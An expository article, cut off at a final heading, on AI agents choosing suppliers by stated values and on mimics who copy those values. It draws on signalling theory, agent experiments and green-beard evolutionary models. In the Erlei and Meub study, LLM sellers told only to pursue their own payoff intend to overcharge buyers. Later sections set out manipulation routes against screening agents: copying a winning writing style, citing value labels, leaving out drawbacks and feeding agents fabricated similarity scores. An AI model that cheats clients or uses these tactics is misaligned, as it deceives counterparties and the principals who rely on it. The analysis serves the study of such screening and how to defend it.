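# Mimicry of stated values when AI agents choose their counterparties

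## Choosing partners by stated values, and when copying the statement pays

Value-based screening means accepting or refusing a counterparty (the agent, person or firm on the other side of a possible deal) according to how well its declared values fit one's own or those of the principal one acts for. The practice now matters for software because language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, have begun to compare suppliers and collaborators for their owners. A candidate that knows which values such an agent looks for can state them, and it is a mimic if it does so without holding them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants and sellers, and their models give fairly exact conditions under which a statement is still informative.

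In an invented example, a furniture maker gives an AI agent a budget for timber and varnish and tells it to buy only from suppliers that share the firm's values, by which the owner means safe working conditions and candour when something goes wrong. The agent screens suppliers by asking each for a statement of principles, comparing the answers with its instructions and rejecting those that fit badly. Parts of this exist already. IBISWorld's *From Automation to Autonomy* describes an automotive supplier whose AI sourcing tool compares bids on cost, quality, delivery and sustainability. Agents can also find one another directly. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for communication between AI agents, an operator publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what its agent can do, and a client reads several candidates' cards before handing over a task. The operator can also sign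 the card cryptographically. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that the signature establishes where the card came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true. The cards describe capabilities rather than values, but a statement of values added to a card would be checked no more than its other claims.

### What a contract leaves open

If the furniture maker could write down everything it wanted from a supplier and enforce every line, the supplier's values would hardly matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why nobody can. The parties do not foresee every circumstance that will affect the deal, and trying to foresee more of them and draft a clause for each is not worth the effort. Clauses also cannot govern conduct that the other side cannot observe or could not prove to a court. The paper's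 example is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. The text looks complete, but the parties do not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Law and shared culture supply the missing terms. The paper is mainly about AI design, where the goals that engineers write down have similar gaps, but its point about trade does not depend on that comparison. A supplier that shares the buyer's idea of fair dealing will settle the hurricane case roughly as the buyer would have, without anyone having to draft a clause for it.

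*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) examines how much a seller's goals matter when the buyer cannot judge the work. The study put copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 into a market for credence goods, which are services such as repairs or medical treatment where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the sellers could tell which. A costly treatment solved either problem and cost the seller 6, while a cheap one solved only the small problem and cost the seller 2. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

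Erlei and Meub ran 600 of these markets as single encounters and varied both the rules and the goal in the sellers' instructions. The goal mattered most when no rule constrained the sellers. In that case, sellers whose instructions named no goal, or only their own payoff, always intended to supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Instructions to care about fairness, or about the joint payoff of buyer and seller, nearly ended this, though some of the costly treatment was still used needlessly. Buyers could not see the instructions, and honest sellers had no way to show their values. Buyers avoided every group of sellers except those that maximised the joint payoff, whose prices were so low that they lost money. Under a liability rule, which obliged sellers to solve the buyer's problem, all buyers entered the market whatever the sellers' goals, although selfish sellers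 still overcharged.

In an earlier experiment, Erlei (2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*) let human sellers delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers who chose one that considered other people's interests strongly outcompeted those who chose a selfish one. The gain in efficiency disappeared when the goal was hidden. But the buyers who could see a goal saw the model's actual goal, not the seller's description of it. A profile that a supplier writes for itself is weaker evidence, and Erlei notes that private disclosure may need some regulation to be more than "cheap talk".

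### When a free statement is believable

In economics, cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot check. Such a message can still be informative, as an example in *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows. A firm, Rayco, wants to place a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. The demanding job needs high ability, while an able person would be bored in the other and do it badly. Only Sally knows her ability. If it is high, her payoff is 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, her payoffs are 0 and 1. She therefore wants the job that suits her and has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe her. But if a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco will learn nothing from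 her claim. Farrell and Rabin call a type "self-signaling" if senders want to be taken for that type only when they really are that type.

Some values are a matter of mutual fit. If a programmer who likes to release rough work early and repair it later is paired with a partner who reviews every line, both will do badly, so neither has much to gain from a false profile. Other values, such as honesty, are ones that everybody wants in a partner. Even dishonest buyers prefer honest suppliers, so every candidate gains by claiming honesty, and the claim alone doesn't show who is honest. Which kind a value is depends more on the payoffs than on the value itself. Working style, for example, stops being a matter of mutual fit once the order is large enough that a badly matched supplier profits from it anyway. This is a problem for the furniture maker, because where contracts leave gaps, a buyer mostly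 has to rely on values that everybody wants, such as candour about defects.

There is good field evidence for mutual fit. In *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, Horton, Johari and Kircher (2024) asked employers on a large online labour market how willing they were to pay more for experienced workers. Answering was free and nobody verified the answers. Some employers knew that job-seekers would see their answer and others knew that they would not, but the spread of answers did not detectably differ between the two groups in any group of occupations, so employers apparently told the truth even when job-seekers would see it. When workers saw the answers, more experienced applicants moved towards employers who asked for experts and bid higher wages there, while employers who asked for beginners received lower bids and far fewer applications. The platform's transaction volume rose by about 3%. The answers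 described what employers wanted, so they are closer to declarations of values than the claims about skill in most labour-market evidence. Each answer also had a drawback for the employer who gave it, either higher wage bids or fewer applicants. That drawback, which a claim to be honest lacks, is probably what kept the answers honest.

In many relationships, the two sides' interests overlap only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled such a relationship between a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it. They proved that in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. They also proved that the message can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

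Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, sets out a standard version of the model, which can be used to put numbers on this. Suppose a supplier's commitment to workplace safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to set its demands at the true level. The supplier wants them set 0.1 higher, because a better opinion brings better terms, but not much higher, because it would then have to meet them. Precise reports cannot last, since every supplier would add a little and every buyer would learn to discount, but reports limited to two words can. Suppliers below 0.3 say "low", and the buyer assumes 0.15, the middle of that range. Suppliers above 0.3 say "high", and the buyer assumes 0.65. A supplier at exactly 0.3 would like to pass for 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, and any supplier below 0.3 does better with "low". If suppliers want to exaggerate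 by 0.25 instead of 0.1, the lower range shrinks to nothing and the buyer learns nothing from the report.

A supplier that wants the order whatever its values are has no incentive to limit its exaggeration. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always prefers a yes to a no, its message conveys no information in any equilibrium. A message that compares two things can be an exception. Suppose a seller has two goods, each worth some amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer who will take at most one. Praising both would tell the buyer nothing, but the seller does not mind which one sells, so it can truthfully say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A screener could similarly ask candidates to rank two values instead of professing both. This requires that neither ranking wins acceptance more often, so it would not work when the principal plainly cares more about one of the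 values. Wolitzky also questions how robust the result is, because the seller might base its message on a slight private preference over the outcome instead of the truth.

### Signals that cost more to fake

A costly signal is instead informative because those who lack the property face a higher cost of sending it or gain less from doing so. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), the classic treatment, models employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In its example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Acquiring *y* units of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, counting time and strain as well as money. Education does not affect output. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers choose not to acquire *y\** units if 1 > 2 − *y\**,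 and the more productive workers choose to acquire them if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any threshold between 1 and 2.

The two groups then send different signals, which economists call separating, and the employer can read each worker's type without error. Spence's model also has pooling outcomes, in which different types send the same signal. An employer may settle on a requirement that tells it nothing about workers' types because everybody meets it, yet any worker who ignored it would be worse off. If education costs both groups the same, it can never separate them. Even a difference in cost may not be enough. If education is available only in amounts of one or three units, one unit does not set the productive workers apart, and three units cost them more than they gain.

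Separation also leaves honest candidates worse off. If the two groups are equally large and no signal exists, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With the signal, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

It is hard to find an equivalent of education when the hidden property is a value. An indifferent supplier can write a paragraph about workplace safety as easily as a sincere one. Carefully tailored writing used to signal some effort, but Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, find that language models have weakened even that signal in job applications. Spence separated signals, which a candidate can alter, from indices, which the candidate cannot, and observed that a person's past record cannot be altered. A supplier can rewrite its principles overnight, but last year's accidents stay on its record as long as it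 trades under the same name.

### How much mimicry a screen can bear

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 40% of candidates share the principal's values and all of those candidates say so. A deal with a real match is worth 10 to the screener, a deal with a mimic is worth −15, and a refusal is worth 0. If a share *q* of those who pass are real matches, the average value of accepting one is 10*q* − 15(1 − *q*). Accepting is therefore better than refusing only if more than 60% of those who pass are real matches. At exactly 60%, the screener breaks even.

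Whether they are depends on the mimicry rate, *m*, the share of non-matching candidates that display the matching signal. For every candidate it examines, a screener that accepts all who pass earns

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × *m* × 15 = 4 − 9*m*.

| Mimicry rate | Candidates who pass | Real matches among them | Gain per candidate examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 4 |
| 2/9 | 53% | 75% | 2 |
| 4/9 | 67% | 60% | 0 |
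| 1 | 100% | 40% | −5 |

At a mimicry rate of 4/9, screening earns nothing. Of 90 candidates, the 36 who match produce a gain of 360, and the 24 of the other 54 who copy the statement produce a loss of 360. If every non-matching candidate copies it, 40% of those who pass are matches, the same share as in the original pool, and the screener would do better to refuse everyone. The statement is informative only because some non-matching candidates don't make it, so a candidate's sincerity does not make its statement more credible.

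In general, with a share *p* of matches, a mimicry rate *m*, a benefit *B* from each match and a loss *L* from each mimic, the screener earns *pB* − (1 − *p*)*mL* per candidate and breaks even at *m* = *pB* / ((1 − *p*)*L*). If only 10% of candidates match, with the other numbers unchanged, a mimicry rate of about 7% wipes out the gain. If 70% match, accepting everyone still earns 2.5 per candidate, so mimicry can remove only the extra gain from screening by the statement. Rare values are therefore the hardest to screen for by declaration, even before considering how tempting they are to copy.

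### The mimic's calculation

For a non-matching candidate, copying pays when the gain from acceptance exceeds the cost of the signal plus the chance of detection times the penalty:

*G* > *c* + *d* × *F*.

If the mimic stands to gain 8, the signal is free and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed 40 to make copying unprofitable. This assumes the mimic keeps the gain when caught. If detection also cancels the deal, the threshold is 32. If the mimic keeps the gain but the signal costs it 3, the threshold is 25. With a free signal and a 5% chance of detection, it rises to 160. The check must also avoid penalizing honest suppliers. If it wrongly condemns 5% of them, a penalty of 40 costs each honest supplier 2 in expectation, and some may decide not to apply.

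*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a sender may stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. In the mimic's condition, *c* and *d* are both zero under cheap talk, so any gain makes copying worthwhile.

Copying is worthwhile only while the statement wins acceptance, which the screener has reason to grant only while few candidates copy. Suppose the statement costs a non-matching candidate 2 and a matching one less, and nobody checks afterwards. If the screener accepts everyone who passes, all the non-matching candidates copy, because the 8 they gain from acceptance exceeds the cost, and the screener loses 5 per candidate. If it instead accepts one passing candidate in four, a copier's expected gain of 2 just covers its cost. The mimicry rate can then settle at 4/9, where the screener has no reason to change its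 acceptance rate because it expects zero profit whether it accepts or rejects those who pass. A signal that costs mimics something, but less than acceptance is worth to them, may therefore leave the screener no better off than if it had dealt with nobody.

In markets for AI agents, the penalty is likely to be the weak term. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep working honestly and earning from its reputation, or cheat once, take what clients have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. The paper is about service quality, but an agent that has won its clients with a false profile faces the same choice. It is deterred by the future business it would lose and the cost of re-entering the market. Both shrink if it can create a new identity cheaply and rebuild a credible record quickly. In the example, a mimic that can return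 under another name at a total cost of 5 faces a penalty of 5, whatever the rules prescribe. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected loss is 1, against a gain of 8. Requiring a stake that the agent forfeits for misconduct would raise the penalty, though Gatta and colleagues note that it can also make honest work more expensive.

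## What language-model agents do with a partner's written profile

A mimic gains from copying a statement of values only if the statement affects whom the screener accepts. Researchers have begun to test this for language-model agents by changing the text about a possible partner and recording what the agent does. Most of these tests vary personality, a shared attribute or a similarity score rather than values in the strict sense, so they are better evidence of how agents read a profile than of how they would judge a supplier's principles.

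### Choosing a collaborator by personality

Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to choose a collaborator for a task from six candidates. The choosing model, called the host, saw only a short profile of each candidate. Five profiles each stressed one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the sixth was average on all of them. Each of the first five paired a strength with a drawback. The conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts" but is slow to depart from a plan, while the agreeable one is warm and cooperative but "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". The prompt told the host that all six ran on the same model, with the same capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. A script shuffled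 their names and order on every trial.

In 150 of the 375 trials, the host had no personality of its own. It chose the conscientious profile in 68.7% of these trials, the open one in 22.0% and the neurotic one in 9.3%, and never chose any of the others. The choice depended mostly on the task. The open candidate won every trial that called for creative ideas, and the conscientious one won about 97% of those on strategic planning and on problem solving. The neurotic candidate was a close rival only in analytical tasks, such as finding the flaws in a claim about bus lanes, where it won 37% of the trials and the conscientious one won 60%. Hosts that chose the neurotic candidate usually said they did so because its profile mentions noticing risks and double-checking work.

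The hosts apparently treated personality as a sign of skill, even though the prompt had ruled out any difference in skill. But they had to pick someone, and the profiles gave them no other basis for choosing. A buyer that could also see prices and past deliveries might give the same personality descriptions much less weight.

No host chose the agreeable profile in any of the 375 trials, although it is the closest to what a buyer wants where a contract leaves gaps. Wang and colleagues contrast this with research on human teams, in which agreeableness is associated with somewhat better performance. However, the profile's wording may explain much of the result. It described a partner that keeps its disagreements to itself, a poor choice for anyone who values candour, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the trait from the effect of that wording.

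In the other 225 trials, the host had one of the five marked personalities. It chose the profile identical to its own in 11.1% of them, below the 16.7% expected from random choice. A fairer baseline is 20%, the rate at which hosts would have picked their own kind if they had chosen exactly as the neutral ones did. Most of the shortfall came from conscientious hosts, which chose a conscientious partner in only 28.9% of trials and mostly chose the neurotic or the open candidate in the rest. They typically reasoned that they could already carry out a plan and needed someone to catch errors or supply ideas.

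This preference for complementary partners probably wouldn't extend to values. A careful planner can benefit from a partner with wilder ideas, but a firm that cares about workplace safety wouldn't want a supplier that doesn't.

### Similar values, similar attributes and similarity scores

In an earlier simulation that did use values, agents trusted each other more when their values were similar. Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, told each of two agents that it was a person who gave extreme importance to one value. They took the values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes power, benevolence and tradition. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The agents, both running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, exchanged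 ten messages about their hobbies or about choosing a home together. Each then reread the conversation and rated its trust in the other. The average ratings, out of 5, were as follows:

| The two agents' values | Home, English | Hobbies, English | Home, Japanese | Hobbies, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Closely related | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| In between | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
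| Opposed | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

The effect is large in English and much weaker in Japanese. In Japanese, agents with opposed values trusted each other slightly more after talking about hobbies than agents in the middle group did. Trust was also higher among agents with values such as benevolence, universalism and conformity, while agents devoted to their own success or pleasure had difficulty establishing it. A mimic might therefore gain by claiming to value benevolence to everyone, without first finding out what a particular screener values.

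These ratings do not contradict the Claude hosts' choices, because the two experiments measured different things. Sakamoto and colleagues' agents never had to turn anyone down, so a high rating does not show that an agent would have picked that partner over another. The Claude hosts had to pick one of six candidates, so their choices do not show how far they trusted the one they picked. One set of agents also had to infer a partner's values from what it wrote in conversation, while the other judged a ready-made description.

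Models respond strongly to descriptions of honesty, a trait everybody wants in a partner. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) gave five models, including GPT-5, accounts of people that suggested high or low competence, benevolence and integrity. The models then made decisions such as how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The correlation between a babysitter's perceived integrity and the hours granted ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.43 for human participants. For loans, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.59, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.11 for humans. Each model rated the person's character and made its decision in the same session, which may have inflated the models' correlations. Even so, the models seem to follow a description more closely than people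 do, and a false description would presumably influence them as much as a true one. However, the experimenters supplied the accounts, and a model might be more sceptical of people who praise themselves.

When there is no job to fill, agents do seem to prefer agents similar to themselves. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) tested four older models in a simulated social network that agents joined one at a time. In the main runs, each newcomer chose three connections from 50 existing members. It saw only how many connections each member had and one attribute, such as age, religious practice or politics. All four models tended to choose members who shared the newcomer's attribute, a pattern sociologists call homophily, and political orientation had the strongest effect. But the newcomers had only popularity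 and that one attribute on which to base their choices.

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) reports the pattern outside the laboratory, on Chirper.ai, a social network whose members are all AI agents. In data from 2023 and 2024, agents tended to follow others whose posts used similarly masculine or feminine language. Their own language also shifted towards that of the agents they followed, so choice explains only part of the resemblance. An agent risks almost nothing by following an account, so this is weak evidence about whom it would trust with an order.

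Merely telling a model how similar it is to another player can change what the model does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score, as a percentage, before one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at the highest scores.

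Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models which test the score supposedly came from, and this made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores said to be based on coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. A candidate might not need to forge a score, because models that worked out the score themselves from another model's answers and reasoning rated that model as very similar to themselves, even on a difficult exam where the two models' answers often differed. Kundu and colleagues warn that agents already in use could be manipulated with fabricated similarity signals.

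Other models may respond to different cues. According to *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 cooperates mainly for instrumental reasons, depending on whether the partner could reciprocate later and whether their goals align. To win over such a model, a mimic would have to profess goals that align with the model's.

### Learning an owner's values from examples

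A screener also needs to know what its owner values, and if it infers this from past decisions, it may instead learn a surface feature that accompanied the value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by first tying the two together and then separating them. In the examples a model sees, a user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that puts justice first and writes informally. The value and the style predict these choices equally well. The test then swaps the two tools' styles and asks the model which the user would choose. The model will predict the informal tool if it has learned the value and the formal one if it has learned the style.

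Across about 105,000 trials, nine models followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, and every model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Forty examples worked no better than a handful. Reasoning step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and explicitly telling the models to use the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

The 30% is not simply an error rate, because the examples fit both explanations and choosing the more visible one is reasonable. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this perfect overlap as a worst case. The 33% is more troubling, since those models had been told to look for a value. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although the larger models in the study did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

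Suppose the furniture maker's agent learns from past orders, and the suppliers the firm kept were candid about defects and also happened to send polished, formal proposals. An agent that generalised at the benchmark's average rate would choose an evasive supplier with a polished proposal over a candid one with a rough proposal seven times in ten, so a mimic would need to copy only the writing style. The owner can reduce this risk by telling the agent that the value at stake is candour, because the models matched options to values very accurately when the prompt named the values.

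### Acting on a value that the owner has named

Even when its instructions name a value, an agent must decide what counts as evidence of it. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested four web agents, which operate a browser for a user. They gave the agents 14 shopping and booking tasks on replicas of sites such as Amazon and Yelp. Some instructions named a value, such as tradition or frugality, some named a concrete preference, such as vegan food, and some named neither. They analyzed 427 completed runs.

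The users' values did steer the agents. For example, agents favored organic products for users who valued universalism, which includes concern for nature. But the agents often accepted thin evidence that a choice matched a value. One agent, choosing a café for a user who valued tradition, set out to find a family-owned or long-established one, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Another reasoned that organic milk was innovative. Agents shopping for a frugal user bought headphones with a discount badge when comparable ones without a badge cost less.

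Searches were also shorter in tasks with promotional badges. When its instructions named a value, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps in tasks with badges and 5.9 in tasks without them. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this, but the gap remained when Gebreegziabher and colleagues controlled for the type of task. When the instructions named no value, the agents tended to choose cheap and popular items. These agents were choosing products, not suppliers. A supplier's claims about its conduct are harder to check than a price, which would, if anything, make an agent screening suppliers more dependent on labels.

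### What a mimic would have to copy

No candidate in these experiments lied to win a deal. Wang and colleagues' candidates never carried out the tasks, though models given the same profiles in a separate check did write in character. Wang and colleagues leave deliberately misleading profiles to future work. Sakamoto and colleagues' agents expressed the values in their prompts, and the experimenters supplied the meaningless similarity scores. The results therefore indicate what an agent might gain from a copied profile, but they do not measure how often agents mimic values or how often a screener would notice.

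What the mimic should copy depends on how the screener works. If the screener works like the Claude hosts, the mimic needs words that suit the task, such as "plans before acting" for a planning job. If the screener has learned from past orders, the mimic needs to look like the suppliers that won them. An outsider may find that look hard to discover unless it is simply polish. If the screener looks for a named value, a label it associates with that value may be enough.

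A mimic can also leave out drawbacks, since it has no reason to admit them. In the personality experiment, all five marked profiles admitted a drawback, and the hosts' reasons suggest that these admissions counted against the agreeable and extraverted candidates. If a screener reads profiles this way, an honest supplier that mentions its late deliveries may lose the order to a mimic that admits no drawbacks.

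## Cooperators who know each other by a mark, and their imitators

Evolutionary theorists have long studied populations in which individuals help only those who carry a certain mark, and what happens when others copy the mark. In their models, successful mimics become more common, because they leave more offspring or because others imitate them. The mimicry rate therefore depends on how successful mimicry has been so far, whereas it was a fixed input in the break-even calculation for a screener. The mark stands for a habit of helping, which is closer to a value than to a skill.

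### The green beard

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible trait, lets them recognise the trait in others and makes them help whoever has it. Richard Dawkins later chose a green beard as the trait. *Sympathy and similarity* (Sigmund, 2009) recounts that Dawkins thought such a gene "too good to be true", since one gene would have to produce the trait, the ability to recognise it and the helping. If the beard can occur without the helping, some individuals will have the beard and receive help without giving any.

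Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, set out the payoffs. Helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, with *b* greater than *c*. When two bearers of the same mark meet, the individual in the left-hand column earns:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Imitator | *b* | 0 |

Individuals with different marks do nothing for each other and earn 0.

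If a share *x* of the bearers are helpers, a helper earns *xb* − *c* on average and an imitator earns *xb*, so the imitator always earns *c* more. With a benefit *b* of 3 and a cost *c* of 1, helpers earn 1.7 and imitators 2.7 when nine bearers in ten are helpers. When one in ten is a helper, helpers earn −0.7 and imitators 0.3. Imitators therefore spread until no helpers remain, and a population that used to earn 2 per meeting earns nothing. Copying the mark doesn't reduce an imitator's payoff in this model, so a single imitator is enough to start the decline.

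Green beards do exist where the mark and the help are physically the same thing. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, one gene codes for a surface protein that sticks to copies of itself on other cells. When food is short, the amoebae stick together and form stalks that disperse their spores. The stickiness serves as mark, recognition and help, and Sigmund considers cheating barely feasible. Yeast cells have a similar gene. A supplier's statement of principles is not tied to its conduct in this way, since one person can write the statement and another run the factory. An AI agent would come closer to a green beard if the text it showed to others also governed its choices, as the constitutions of the AI agents in Chassang's farming economy are meant to do.

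### The secret handshake

A new mark can also move a population from a bad convention to a better one. Robson's 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games* considers games with several stable conventions, some of which give everyone higher payoffs than others. A mutant sends a costless signal and looks for the same signal in its partners. It follows the better convention with partners who send the signal and the old one with everyone else.

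Suppose two firms earn 4 each if both open their books and 2 each if both keep them closed. If only one opens its books, it earns 0 and the other earns 3. Where everyone else's books are closed, a firm that opens its own to everyone earns 0 from every partner and fails. But firms that recognize each other by a private signal can open their books only to each other. They earn 2 from outsiders, like everyone else, and 4 from each other, so they spread however few they are at first.

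Whether an imitator can spoil this cooperation depends on the game. A firm that copies the signal but keeps its books closed earns 3 from a signalling partner, less than the 4 it would earn by opening them, so it has no reason to pretend. This resembles Farrell and Rabin's case in which only an able Sally wants the demanding job. In the green-beard game, a handshake also lets the first helpers find each other among defectors. But an imitator earns *b* from them, more than the *b* − *c* they earn from each other, so the signal is useful only until someone copies it.

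The signal must also be new. Heller and Mohlin (2019) note in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that the argument has a problem if the existing population already uses every available message, because newcomers then have no message they can use to recognize each other. A group of sincere firms probably could not find one another through stock claims of integrity or concern for safety, because so many firms already make these claims.

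### Marks that change faster than imitators can copy them

If imitators make a mark useless by copying it, helpers can switch to another. Jansen and van Baalen (2006) called this "beard chromodynamics", because green beards may be replaced by red or blue ones. In their model, separate genes determine the mark and the behaviour, and individuals interact with their neighbours. Traulsen and Nowak asked whether changing marks could sustain cooperation without that spatial structure, in a finite population where anyone may meet anyone.

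Their model has *K* possible marks, and an individual with any mark can be a cooperator or a defector, so there are 2*K* types. At each step one individual compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's mark and behaviour, which is more likely the better the other has done. An individual occasionally switches to another type at random.

Defectors eventually appear with whatever mark the cooperators are using, and they take over. A lone cooperator with a new mark then earns nothing, but neither do the defectors around it, so it is at no disadvantage. If another cooperator with the same mark happens to appear, the two help each other and their type spreads. In one run with 50 individuals, defectors took over under the first mark after each individual had had about 24 opportunities to learn. Cooperation returned under a second mark after about 90 opportunities, and defectors appeared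 with that mark after about 120.

Traulsen and Nowak derive the condition under which cooperators are nevertheless the more common type on average over time. A simple version of their argument adds up payoffs from two contests. When a cooperator competes with a defector of the same mark, the table above applies: the cooperator's row sums to (*b* − *c*) − *c* and the defector's to *b*. When their marks differ, the cooperator earns *b* − *c* with its own kind and all other meetings yield 0. If all switches between types are equally likely, the contest between different marks comes up *K* − 1 times as often. Cooperators have the advantage if their total exceeds the defectors' total:

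*K*(*b* − *c*) − *c* > *b*, which is the same as *b*/*c* > (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1).

With two marks, the recipient must gain more than 3 times what the helper loses, but with eleven, 1.2 times is enough. As the number of marks grows, the threshold approaches 1, below which helping produces no overall gain.

The number of marks matters here because it affects how fast cooperators can escape their imitators. The general condition is *b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*/*v*, where *u* is the rate at which individuals change their behaviour but keep their mark, and *v* is the rate at which they change both. Roughly, *u* determines how soon defectors appear under an existing mark, and *v* how soon cooperators start again under a new one. If *u* is ten times *v*, help must be worth more than 21 times its cost.

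Cooperation is much harder to sustain when separate genes control mark and behaviour, because abandoning a mark that imitators have adopted and resuming cooperation then takes two simultaneous mutations. If ten binary genes encode the mark and each mutates once in a thousand copyings, the threshold is about 201. Traulsen and Nowak therefore think their mechanism is more plausible for culture than for genes. Someone who sees that cooperation under a red mark has failed might decide to try again under a blue one, changing mark and behaviour together.

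Their formula assumes rare switches and weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. In a very large population, or one where switches are frequent, every mark always has a few defectors, so new cooperators have no safe mark to start under. Sigmund describes a later model, by Antal and colleagues, with unlimited marks. Even in the most favourable case, where marks change often and behaviour rarely, the benefit of cooperation must be slightly more than twice its cost. He adds that the results depend heavily on these rates, about which there was little data.

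For declared values, both rates are probably high, since rewording a statement of principles takes minutes and so does copying the new wording. A buyer that wants honest strangers to apply must tell them what it is looking for, and mimics can read the same notice. Changing the mark is more useful for partners who already know each other and can share the new one privately. According to Traulsen and Nowak, some file-sharing networks have worked this way, admitting only acquaintances of existing members to keep out people who downloaded files without contributing any. They add that such barriers can fail in the long run, and the cooperators then have to start a new network.

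### What counts as a cheat

Some models produce high levels of cooperation because their agents can cheat only in limited ways. In an influential 2001 model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, each of 100 agents had a tolerance and a mark, a number between 0 and 1. An agent helped a partner if their marks differed by no more than its tolerance. Helping reduced the agent's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Agents that did badly copied the mark and tolerance of those that did better. Cooperation became common, but, as Traulsen and Nowak observe, the model didn't allow agents to cheat a partner with the same mark. Even an agent with zero tolerance had to help partners whose marks were identical to its own.

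Later simulations of the same model allowed for more thorough cheats, with these results over the last 1,000 of 30,000 generations:

| What the least helpful agents can do | Encounters that end in help |
|---|---|
| Refuse everyone except exact doubles | 73.8% |
| Refuse everyone, by letting their tolerance fall below zero | 3.8% |
| Switch off helping altogether, with a chance of switching it on again | 1.6% |
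| Switch off helping for good | 0.0% |

Restricting agents to their immediate neighbours and making mutation rarer raised the second figure to 86.6% and the third to 15.7%, while the last stayed at zero. Agents that had the mark but could no longer help others usually displaced everyone else within 10 to 20 generations.

The collapse reached zero partly because agents could lose the ability to help but never regain it, and because no new helpers arrived from outside, whereas honest firms do enter real markets. But its speed shows that selection strongly favoured the cheats, and that one-way mutation alone did not eliminate the helpers. Traulsen and Nowak's defectors resemble the agents in the third row, because their successors can become cooperators again. A supplier whose owner never meant to honour its stated principles is more like the agents in the fourth row.

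### Character that others can inspect at a price

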